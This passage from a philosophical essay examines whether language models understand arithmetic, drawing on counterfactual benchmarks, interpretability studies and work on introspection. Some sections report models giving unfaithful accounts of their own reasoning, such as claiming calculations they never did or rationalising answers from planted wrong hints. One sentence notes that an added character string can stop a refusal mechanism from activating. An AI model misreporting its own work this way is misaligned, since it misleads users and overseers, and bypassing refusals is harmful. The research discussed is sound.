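We cannot ask the circuit the remaining kind of question, such as "What would the answer be if 55 + 71 were 127?" The natural reply is 14, but the circuit has no input that could express the supposition. Training a network on a table with that one entry changed would only produce a network for a different table.

Such questions interest philosophers because mathematics sometimes seems to explain physical facts. Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley discuss a well-known example in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (2017). Some North American cicadas emerge from the ground every 13 years, and a common explanation is that 13 is prime. Predators whose numbers peak every two years would coincide with these cicadas only every 26 years, but could coincide with cicadas on a 12-year cycle every time they emerged. If explanations show what would have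 been different, this one should show what would have happened if 13 had not been prime. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley suppose that 13 also had the factors 2 and 6, change the rest of mathematics as little as the supposition allows, and conclude that the cicadas would not have had 13-year cycles.

One objection comes from the standard theory of what-if statements, which David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed. On this theory, we judge such a statement by considering the possible situations in which its supposition is true and choosing those most like the actual situation. There is no possible situation in which 55 + 71 is 127, so every statement about what would follow if it were is trivially true. "The answer would be 14" and "the answer would be 50" are then equally true, and neither can explain anything. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley therefore need a different theory for these cases.

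Even with such a theory, it is hard to say what should stay fixed. Since 54 + 71 is 125, and raising a number by one raises the total by one, 55 + 71 has to be 126. To suppose that it is 127, we must give up one of those two facts, and either choice affects other sums. We could change only this sum, but then we would have an operation rather like quus, and the question would arguably no longer be about addition.

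A defender can reply that ordinary suppositions have the same difficulty. To say what would have happened had a driver been sober, we also have to decide what else to hold fixed, and we usually manage. That reply is fair for explanation, but an examiner needs agreed answers, and there may be none to a question that supposes a false sum. Questions about a changed convention have definite answers that a system can't get from its table, so they are the most useful of the three kinds for testing.

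### GPT-4 in base 9

Unlike a small network, a language model can read the words "in base 9". In base 9, each column is worth nine times the one to its right, instead of ten times as in base 10. The digits 55 and 71 then stand for fifty and sixty-four, and their sum, one hundred and fourteen, is written 136. The new base changes only how we write numbers, whereas a new modulus changes the operation itself. In both cases, someone who knows the general method has to replace one number in it, which for base 9 means carrying at nine instead of ten.

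In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. In the bases other than 10, they used only sums whose answers differ from those in base 10, so a model that ignored the instruction would get them all wrong. They also checked whether the model understood the convention by asking it which number follows a given one, such as 20 after 18 in base 9. The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy on the additions when the researchers told it to think step by step, along with its scores on the check.

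| Base | Addition, no examples | Next-number check | Addition, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 91.0 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 100.0 | 88.7 |

In base 9, GPT-4 could usually count to the next number but got most sums wrong. Wu and colleagues argue that a general procedure for addition should work about equally well in every base, and that GPT-4 must have relied partly on procedures tied to base 10. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in 9 and 11, which are closer to 10, so familiarity with a base seems to have mattered more than its similarity to base 10.

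Accuracy also fell on a programming task. Wu and colleagues described an imaginary version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4's accuracy at working out what short programs would output fell from 73.5 per cent with ordinary Python to 24.8 per cent with the imaginary version.

With 16 worked examples, GPT-4 answered most of the sums in every base, which it could hardly have done from memorised base-10 answers. So these results don't show that it was only reciting. Wu and colleagues say reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also suspect people would do worse in an unfamiliar base if hurried, but not if they had plenty of time. Longer reasoning gives a model something like that extra time.

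### Newer models under changed rules

Since then, models have learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) shows some answers from such models to a version of the task from Wu and colleagues. To add 66 and 50 in base 7, one answer converts them to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds these to get 83, and converts the total back to base 7, giving 146. Another adds the columns directly in base 7.

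It is debatable whether the detour through base 10 should count against a model. Wu and colleagues discuss a similar strategy in music, where someone recalls a tune in its usual key and then shifts it to another. They think relying on this strategy may be a sign that the person learned the tune too narrowly, though they note that musicians often do it. For an ability theorist, a reliable detour is good enough, and knowing how to convert between bases shows a grasp of what a base is. The detour is also sensible for a model like Llama, whose addition neurons work in cycles that suit decimal numbers.

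In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, using numbers of one to ten digits and allowing 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once. The models did worst on base-7 multiplication, where they failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40 per cent of the problems. Unusual conventions were therefore still a problem for these models, which are smaller and older than the leading ones of late 2026.

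A single success in 32 attempts is weak evidence of an ability. On three-digit additions in base 7, the smallest model solved 8 per cent of the problems on the first attempt and 98 per cent within 32 attempts. On any one attempt, it was like Sullivan's beginner at the potter's wheel, who sometimes makes a vase. The repeated attempts do show that the model could sometimes find the right method for these additions, whereas it never solved a base-7 multiplication of seven or more digits.

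Changes of base may be too familiar to be a good test, since many textbooks cover them. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) generates new problems for each test from nine kinds of rule change. For example, a plus sign may mean multiplication, two digits may swap places, or the result may wrap round at a modulus. A model can either read the changed rule or work it out from examples.

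Given examples but not the rule, GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, got 73.7 per cent right with 8 examples and 87.7 per cent with 512. With neither, it scored 19.8 per cent, because ordinary arithmetic sometimes gives the right answer by coincidence. For instance, 2 + 2 is still 4 if the plus sign means multiplication. When O'Brien and colleagues removed such questions, no model scored above 0.4 per cent without examples.

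A what-if question normally states the change, so the scores with a stated rule matter more here. Qwen2.5 72B, an older model, got 81.7 per cent right when it had the rule but no examples, compared with 51.3 per cent when it had 512 examples but no rule. Much of its difficulty was therefore in finding the rule. At first, models tended to fall back on ordinary arithmetic, but as they saw more examples, they more often made mistakes in carrying out the new procedure.

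Models also tend towards familiar answers when a question changes facts instead of rules. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) gave models tables with altered entries and compared their answers with those for the original tables. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both when it only had to look up one entry. On questions that needed longer reasoning, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell from 94.59 to 89.19 per cent. That drop is much smaller than GPT-4's in base 9, but the tasks are too different for the comparison to measure progress.

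Many what-if questions that people care about have no single right answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 of them for a test called WhatIfBench, including what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Half of the score measures how clearly an answer states the causal links in its story, and half measures how well it meets criteria written for the question, such as staying with the supposition and covering the main mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored 64.62 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.11, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.33. Common faults included missing steps and reverting to the world as it is.

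These scores are not percentages of right answers, and the first half doesn't check whether the causal links are true. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, marked the answers, which may have favoured GPT-5.5. The test is closer to what Woodward had in mind than changed arithmetic is, but it measures the ability less exactly. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### A researcher's what-if and a model's own

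Researchers also ask what-if questions about a model, but the results are not the model's own answers. In the modular-addition network, a researcher could replace the activations that represent 55 with those that represent 56. If the output changed from 13 to 14, the researcher would have learned how the network behaves when its internal state is different and, by Woodward's test, would understand the network better. This would not show that the network itself can answer what-if questions, just as swapping a gear to see whether a clock runs fast does not show that the clock knows what a different gear would do.

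The ability account requires the model to be given the change as part of a question and to work out for itself what follows. Asking the model for a sum in base 9 meets this condition. In the patching experiments on months, Llama answered "February" after researchers put the result of 6 + 8 into its activations. These experiments don't meet the condition, because nobody had asked Llama to suppose anything.

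Typing 56 + 71 into the small network is a borderline case of having it answer a what-if question. The network produces the output itself, since nobody has altered its internal workings, but it receives an ordinary sum with no connection to 55 + 71. A person who considers what would have happened with 56 knows that 13 is the actual answer and 14 is the answer under the supposition. With the network, the person at the keyboard has to keep the two cases apart. A language model can do this itself within a conversation, and it fails to do so when its answer drifts back to the actual world or to ordinary arithmetic.

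Interventions still give an ability theorist evidence about how a model would answer questions it hasn't been asked. If researchers changed the activity that carries a digit in a base-9 sum, and the answer changed as base-9 addition requires, they would have a reason to expect right answers to other sums in that base. But a model can pass such a test and still get the question wrong, as Llama did when it added correctly and then named the wrong month.

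## Explaining the answer

A system can answer what-if questions about sums using only numbers, but four of Hills's six abilities involve explanations, and two of those four require language. The network that adds modulo 113 outputs only numbers. If understanding why something is so requires being able to explain it, the network fails the test regardless of what researchers find in its circuit.

### Whether understanding needs words

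One argument for requiring explanation is that explaining makes people better at other things. A speaker in Edge's *Learning By Thinking* says people explain past events because the process of explaining is crucial to predicting and intervening later. For example, a couple who work out why their wiring caught fire know what to check in their next house. So explaining is useful, but that may be because it leads to understanding, which someone could also reach another way.

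A stronger argument is based on reflection. Some epistemologists value understanding because people can examine what they understand and use it to decide what to believe. Suppose two pupils disagree about whether 60 + 70 is 17 or 18 modulo 113. A pupil who can state her reason can check it for mistakes, while a pupil who just thought of the number 18 can only insist on it. Like the second pupil, the network could not check its answer if damage to its weights made it output 18.

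The case against starts from skills that people can't put into words. The reference entry *knowledge, explicit vs implicit* defines implicit knowledge as knowledge that a person can't bring directly to consciousness or articulate. The psychologist Zoltan Dienes, in *The role of implicit and explicit knowledge in understanding mathematics*, gives the example of native-language grammar. English speakers say "a lovely little old house" and notice at once that "an old little lovely house" sounds wrong. They apply the rule even to adjectives they have never heard together, though few could state it. *The Unity of Understanding* (2017) adds that practical activity can show understanding or the lack of it, as when someone gives up on assembling a gadget and admits to not understanding how it goes together.

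These examples show that people can understand a language, or how to do something, without being able to explain it. They are less convincing as evidence that people can understand why something is so without being able to explain it. Most English speakers know that "an old little lovely house" is wrong, but if they can't say anything about the reason, we would naturally say that they don't understand why it is wrong. Hills is concerned with understanding why, though she allows for an implicit kind.

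Giving a reason doesn't always take words. A child too shy to speak could pick out the reason why 60 + 70 comes to 17 modulo 113 by turning a wheel with 113 marks and pointing to the place where it passes zero. The network has no way to output a reason of any kind. It could still understand how to add modulo 113, but even if we didn't require words, we would have grounds to doubt that it understands why a particular sum comes out as it does.

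### Carrying the one

Language models can explain their answers, but the explanations may not describe how they reached those answers. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. The model gave the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Its circuit had instead combined an estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. The researchers had asked for the sum in one word, so the model had no written working to look back on.

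Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written. It had to learn to do the sums without such guidance, and developed its own methods.

A model that can't say how it adds may still understand addition, because explaining why 36 + 59 is 95 is a different ability from reporting what happened inside whoever did the sum. Hills asks only for the explanation, which is that 6 and 9 make one ten and five ones, and that ten joins the three tens and five tens to make nine tens. This reason is the same for everyone, however they found the answer.

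By this standard, the model's reply correctly explained the answer but misreported how the model had computed it. An accurate report, such as "I estimated that the total was about 92 and worked out that it ended in 5", would have been a poor explanation because it doesn't explain why the total is near 92 or why it ends in 5.

Someone who asks "How did you get that?" may want to know how you reached the answer or why it is right. A pupil who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 may tell a teacher that 7 × 7 is 49 and another 7 makes 56. This is a false account of how the pupil reached the answer, but the teacher may well be satisfied, because it shows that the pupil knows why the answer is right.

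The reply about carrying is therefore no evidence against Hills's second ability. It isn't strong evidence for it either, since the same explanation appears in countless textbooks and a model could recite it. To find out, a tester would have to ask for something less standard, such as what is wrong with a sum in which another pupil forgot to carry, or why nobody ever has to carry a 2 when adding two numbers. (Two digits and a carried 1 come to 19 at most.)

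In other cases, a false report does more damage. When the researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily work out, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. When they gave it a hard problem with a wrong hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce steps that led to it. By contrast, when it needed the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active, as its written steps implied.

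Anyone can check a sum of two small numbers, but a reader who can't check the cosine has only the claimed calculation as a reason to believe the answer. If the model never did the calculation, that reason disappears. The evidence that it didn't is limited, however, because Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts.

### How well people report their own thinking

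Psychologists have long doubted that people can report accurately on how they think. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which researchers asked people about something that had changed their behaviour. In one, volunteers took painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to repeat it. The researchers gave some of them a good reason, such as the importance of the research, and others a poor one. Those given the poor reason learned better the second time and showed a weaker physical response to the shocks. The usual interpretation is that they had justified taking part by deciding that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet when asked, they didn't rate the shocks as significantly less painful than the others did.

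In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen freely to do so moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they described their new opinion, so they had apparently not noticed any change.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that when people say what influenced them, they judge plausible causes using general theories about why people do things, rather than observing their own mental processes. Their reports are accurate when the theory happens to be right. Claude's reply about carrying fits this description closely. It is a good theory of how people add two-digit numbers, but it was wrong about how the model adds them.

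Critics of this conclusion objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of a study by Nisbett and another colleague also found clear evidence that the subjects did have access to their mental processes. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and the psychologists Ericsson and Simon as typical of how widely views on introspection differ.

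The argument about understanding depends only on the less controversial claim, that nobody can say how they retrieve a memorised fact. Nisbett and Wilson borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller, in which people asked for their mother's maiden name answer at once but can only say that it just came to them. Most adults retrieve 6 + 9 = 15 in the same way, and we don't conclude that they fail to understand addition. A mistaken or missing report shouldn't count against a model's understanding of a sum if it doesn't count against a person's.

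An adult who says "it just came to me" is right, and one who carries a 1 in her head can usually say that she did. Claude, however, gave a definite account of steps that the researchers didn't find. This failure of self-knowledge matters to anyone who wants to use a model's explanations as evidence about its circuits.

### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers ask for explanations partly because a pupil who can give a good one can usually do related tasks too. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this inference can fail for language models. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't. They call such failures potemkins, after the villages that were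 supposedly all façade.

Their argument begins with why exams work for people. Let $X$ be all the statements and examples relevant to a concept, such as the haiku. An interpretation $f$ labels each item in $X$ as valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when the middle line should have 7, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a single question about the definition will reveal it. If $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have, a good exam is a small set of questions $S$ such that

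$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

Mancoridis and colleagues call $S$ a keystone set. The guarantee covers only interpretations in $F_h$, so a model that misunderstands concepts in ways that people don't could answer every question in $S$ correctly and still have the wrong interpretation.

To measure how often this happens, they chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, including the Shakespearean sonnet, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each concept, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they also asked it to judge whether examples fit the concept, write its own example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

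Two further tests checked whether models gave consistent answers. In one, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. The other began with an exam question that the model had answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions, answered them, some deliberately wrongly, and then marked the answers. The researchers counted the marks that differed from those they expected.

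For tasks where guessing would be right half the time, they doubled the error rates, so a score of 1 means no better than chance. The table converts these scores back into ordinary percentages.

| Model | Wrong when judging examples | Wrong when producing one | Wrong when editing one | Disagreed with its own example | Unexpected mark for its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 | 30.5 | 18 |
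| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 4.5 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 | 9.5 | 41 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 6.5 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 | 6.5 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 | 2 | 25 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 8 | 33 |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 1.5 | 33 |

The models defined the concepts almost perfectly but made many mistakes in using them. How far this shows a lack of understanding depends on the task. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but couldn't write one in correct iambic pentameter, and we would say they lack skill rather than misunderstand the word. Judging examples is a fairer test because it requires only recognition, and the models judged correctly nearly three times out of four. The study also has no human scores for comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues use selected examples to support the claim that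 people wouldn't fail in these ways.

A definition is also a weak test, since pupils can memorise it. The researchers anticipate this objection and agree that nobody would credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula before seeing her apply it a few times. They therefore simulated longer exams, which combined the definition with several correct judgments of examples. Models that passed did only modestly better afterwards. But the standard was severe, because a model then had to answer ten more questions, all correctly. A model that got each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently, would meet that standard in only about 60 per cent of cases.

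The results of the two tests of self-agreement are hard to reconcile. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 disagreed with their own examples most often, yet they were among the three models that did best at marking their own answers. Gemini 2.0 did well on the first test and worst on the second. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, we would expect them to rank the models more similarly. In one marking error, Claude had correctly answered that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but did not accept that answer when marking it. A mistake like that might come from carelessness on a fiddly question as easily as from a confused concept of cousinhood.

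The newest models in the study, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, almost never contradicted their own examples. Yet R1 got more than half of the editing tasks wrong, and both models still often misgraded their own answers. R1's mistakes may therefore be closer to those of the person who consistently applies the wrong idea of a haiku. Much stronger models have since replaced all nine in the study, so these error rates shouldn't be applied to current models.

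In Hills's terms, giving a correct definition is closest to the second ability, explaining in one's own words, and judging a new example is closest to the fourth, drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. A person who succeeds at one is likely to succeed at the other. Whatever the exact rates, success at one was a less reliable sign of success at the other in these models, so anyone testing a model has to test both.

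### Training models to describe their own workings

Hills doesn't require people to report how they reached an answer, but philosophers who equate understanding with knowing an explanation have reason to want such reports. On their view, a correct explanation in words is stronger evidence of understanding if it expresses the same representation that produced the answer. Claude's account of carrying the 1 doesn't meet this condition. Researchers have studied whether models could give reports that meet it.

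Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing methods of analysis to collect facts about a model's internal workings, and then trained models to state those facts in words. They call the model under study the target and the model that describes it the explainer. The explainers learned to answer three kinds of question:

- What kind of input activates a given feature? For a feature that responds to Tokyo, Paris and New York, a good answer would be "city names".
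- If researchers patch in activity from another prompt, does the target's output change, and to what?
- If a hint such as "Hint: B" disappears from a multiple-choice question, does the target's answer change, and to what?

The researchers' main hypothesis was that models have privileged access to themselves, so a model trained to describe its own workings would describe them more accurately than another model given the same training. The results for interventions supported this. When the target was Qwen3-8B, a trained copy of it described the effect of patching completely correctly in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for a trained Llama-3.1-8B. For removing hints, the figures were 83 and 58 per cent.

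Without this training, Qwen3-8B scored only 5 per cent on patching and 9 per cent on hints. It predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing it changed the answer about half the time. An untrained model's account of what influenced it was therefore nearly worthless in this test, but training on tens of thousands of examples improved it greatly.

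The results for features suggest that a model describes a target better when the two are similar. When Llama-3.1-8B was the target, it scored 76 out of 100 at describing its own features. Two close relatives, the earlier Llama-3-8B and a version of the target trained to follow instructions, both scored 77. Qwen3-8B scored 70, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74 at best. A model therefore doesn't need to be the target to describe it well, as long as its activations are similar. Copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5, so the explainers had learned more than a list of labels.

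Li and colleagues point out that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. Training changes the explainer but not the target, so the finished explainer describes the model as it was before training. They also warn that when much depends on such descriptions, people should still check them against experiments on the model's internals. The explainers also answered set questions in a set format, and a model that can predict the effect of a hint may still be unable to say, on request, how it added 36 and 59.

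### What introspection would take

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that claims of introspection in language models go beyond the evidence. The first of their two conditions for introspection is privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states in a way nobody could reproduce from the input alone. A wife who hears the same joke as her husband may correctly predict that he will find it funny. If he predicts his own reaction the same way she does, he isn't introspecting.

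The second condition is that the report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "I produced that answer by guessing". Privileged access doesn't guarantee this. Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of some internal state exceeds a limit. The rule depends on internal states and may be highly reliable, but it doesn't monitor anything in their sense.

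Singh and colleagues re-examined earlier experiments with these conditions in mind. In one, researchers had measured a model's activations as it read sentences about everyday actions, some of them morally wrong, and used these activations to sort the sentences into two groups. After seeing examples labelled by group, the model could predict the group of a new sentence, apparently by accessing its own internal states. But the groups largely matched whether the actions were right or wrong, which anyone can see from the sentences. When Singh and colleagues scrambled the moral labels so that the groups still reflected the model's activations but no longer had a recognisable meaning, accuracy fell almost to what the model would get by always choosing the more common group.

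In another experiment, models had to predict how strongly they would hold on to a known fact when the prompt contradicted it, for instance by saying that Rome is the capital of France. A simple classifier given only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models. It had no access to any conflict, so the models' success didn't show that they had examined their own internal states.

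The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic. He added activity representing a concept to a Claude model's internal states and asked the model whether it detected an injected "thought". It sometimes did, and it rarely reported one when he had added nothing. This meets the first condition, because the change was internal. But every injection also made the model's state unusual, so the model might have detected only that something was unusual.

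To separate these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the model's activations alone but gave it an odd prompt, which said that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Lindsey's result had held for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, but both models often classified these trials as injections too. When the models could choose between "odd prompt", "injection" and "neither", Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen tended to choose "neither".

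Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's own model, and they don't conclude that models are unable to introspect. They expect researchers could train models to tell the two kinds of trial apart, but think this training might create a special mechanism for the task rather than reveal a general ability. That possibility is also a reason for caution about Li and colleagues' results. In their tests of interventions, a trained copy of the target predicted the target's behaviour better than a different model did, which supports privileged access. But a trained Qwen3-8B might predict the effect of removing a hint by working out what it would answer without one, and it could do this without representing anything about its own states. Singh and colleagues make the same point about an earlier study of models that predicted their own behaviour.

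The second condition is demanding. Some philosophers think people know their own minds largely by inference, the same way they know other people's, and Singh and colleagues say this weaker kind of introspection would be easier for a model to achieve. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people often fall short of the stronger kind too.

### Whether an explanation draws on the cause of the answer

Even an accurate explanation may have no connection with what produced the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for claims that the two are connected, and applies it to a case where the cause is known.

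Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert. This made three small models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. The models then had to complete the sentence "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Qwen3-1.7B mentioned the expert in 1.75 per cent of its explanations, Llama-3.2-3B in 0.43 per cent and Qwen3-8B in 6.43 per cent.

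These explanations leave out what influenced the model, and they also justify a wrong answer. Claude's account of the sum had only the first fault, because it correctly explained a correct answer.

Leaving out the expert doesn't show that the expert had no influence on the explanation. The part of the model that produces the explanation may never use the information, or it may use it without mentioning it, and the text would look the same. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the model, and Eftekharizadeh argues that the usual interventions are easy to misread. The remedy is to repeat each intervention with a control that resembles it as closely as possible but carries no information about the variable in question. Only the difference counts:

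$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0),$$

where $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the intervention that is supposed to act through the expert's opinion and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of the control.

One patching experiment, for example, took activity from the run in which the model chose its answer and inserted it into the run in which the model explained the choice. This changed the model's predictions for the explanation by 0.194, but activity from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting activity from another run, whatever that activity represented, so it is little evidence of a connection between the choice and the explanation. The experiments in which Llama added months pass this kind of check, because activity from different sums made the model name different months, as the researchers had predicted.

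A more refined method located a direction in the activations that encoded which option the expert had named. The direction was accurate, with an $r^2$ of about 0.95 in Llama-3.2-3B, but removing it changed the predictions for the explanation by only about 0.28 per cent as much as a real change in the expert's opinion would. This effect was statistically clear and larger than the effect of removing a random direction of a similar kind. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and found a new direction by the same procedure, removing that direction produced 61 to 76 per cent of the original effect. Most of the apparent connection therefore didn't depend on what the expert had said.

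A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test in one version of the experiment, but the intervention changed its activations about three times as much as one control did and about twelve times as much as the other, which might explain the result. For the other three models, a connection is "not established". A connection may still exist, because the explanation might draw on the expert's opinion by a route that the experiments didn't test. The models were also small, and they wrote short explanations without reasoning first.

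The three studies set different standards for a model's account of itself. Li and colleagues require the account to match what researchers find inside the model. Eftekharizadeh wants evidence that the cause of the answer also influences the account. Singh and colleagues require the model to represent its own state. Claude's account of 36 + 59 fails the first standard, and researchers could test it against the second. They could keep the answer at 95, replace the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, and check whether the explanation changes in a way that it doesn't after an unrelated replacement.

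## Whether the abilities need a common source

A teacher who hears a pupil explain why 60 + 70 is 17 modulo 113 will expect the pupil to be able to work out 80 + 90, spot a mistake in a classmate's sum and use a different modulus, because these abilities tend to come together in people. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this inference is unsafe for language models. A model's output comes from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, and the mechanisms behind one ability may have little to do with those behind another.

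They call the usual picture monophonic, because it assumes a single mechanism behind everything a person's understanding lets her do. Language models, in their view, are polyphonic, because many mechanisms contribute to each word. They think this matters to anyone who has to decide whether to trust a model. A doctor may consult one because a case is unusual. A score of 95 per cent on a medical benchmark then helps her little, since she can't tell whether the mechanisms that produced the score also work on a case like this one.

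### Unsafe inferences

If many mechanisms contribute to an answer, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks understanding, because a good mechanism may be present without determining the output. A right answer is also weak evidence of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The model did this reliably, but it used actors' names that happened to be associated with good or bad reviews in the training data. Swapping a name for one with the opposite association often reversed the model's judgment.

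Researchers who look inside a model can still wrongly conclude that it doesn't understand some cases of a task. They may find a sound circuit for the task, then meet cases where that circuit stays inactive and a different one performs the task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuits that each perfectly perform a standard naming task, completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Of the parts found in either circuit, only 4.1 per cent are in both.

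Finding a crude shortcut behind an answer also doesn't show that no understanding is involved. In people, it often does indicate a lack of understanding. For example, a pupil who adds whenever a word problem contains "more" probably doesn't understand the problem. But Claude's rough estimate of 36 + 59 is a crude shortcut too, and Claude gets the exact total by combining it with a separate calculation of the last digit.

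### Four conditions

Queloz and Beckmann propose asking which circuitry produced an output. They call circuitry sound if its states correspond to the parts of the subject that matter for the task and it would reliably give correct answers if it controlled the output. A model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from sound circuitry. This circuitry may consist of parts that are inadequate on their own, and it may differ from one case to the next. The model must contain such circuitry, activate it and apply it correctly, and the circuitry must control the output.

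A medical example shows what it means for a model to contain sound circuitry. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and had it complete a sentence naming another symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The researchers found that the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which in turn activated features for its other symptoms, although the model could have reached the same answer from words that often occur together in medical texts. When they suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model chose decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis.

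A model can contain a good mechanism and fail to activate it. For example, many language models have a mechanism for refusing dangerous requests, but adding a certain string of characters to a request can keep that mechanism inactive.

The model whose predictions of taxi routes implied impossible streets seems to have activated the right circuitry but misapplied it. Queloz and Beckmann, in a forthcoming paper with Freitas, report finding an accurate map of Manhattan in the model's activations. On trips twice as long as those in training, or with forced detours, the model represented its position on the map too weakly. Noise could then activate the wrong intersection, and the model predicted an illegal turn. Someone with a perfect map makes similar mistakes when she loses track of where she is.

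Closing brackets in computer code is an example of sound mechanisms without control. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven models lines such as "print(str(str(str(123", which needs four closing brackets. All the models closed one or two brackets perfectly, but most did badly with three or four, and every version of GPT-2 scored zero with four. In CodeLlama-7b, a single attention head chose the right number of brackets almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96 per cent. When the researchers strengthened the most reliable parts of each model, some models improved from 0 to about 100 per cent.

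By contrast, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that does control the output. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B determine whether it continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". When the researchers replaced the activity of the other neurons of this type with averages, the model's preference for the right verb barely changed. When they did the same to the 200, the preference almost disappeared.

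Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the circuitry is, and hold is how reliably the model applies that circuitry and lets it control the output. A model with deep understanding and a weak hold can have the same patchy results as one with shallow understanding and a firm hold. More training on the subject might help the shallow model, while the other needs to use its existing circuitry more reliably.

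A critic could object that this makes understanding too easy to find. Among thousands of components, some will favour the right answer, and the success is then partly due to the researchers who pick them out afterwards. The bracket experiment is open to this objection because Rai and colleagues counted a component as sound if it was at least 70 per cent accurate on two of four very similar tasks. The requirement that the circuitry's states correspond to the subject is meant to exclude lucky components, and the medical example meets it much better than the bracket experiment does.

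### Arithmetic as a collection of rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic neither by a general method nor from memory. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems that apply one of the four basic operations to two numbers, such as 226 − 68. They used patching to find a circuit that accounts for 96 per cent of the model's performance on problems it gets right. In each of the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent of the layer) are enough for any one operation.

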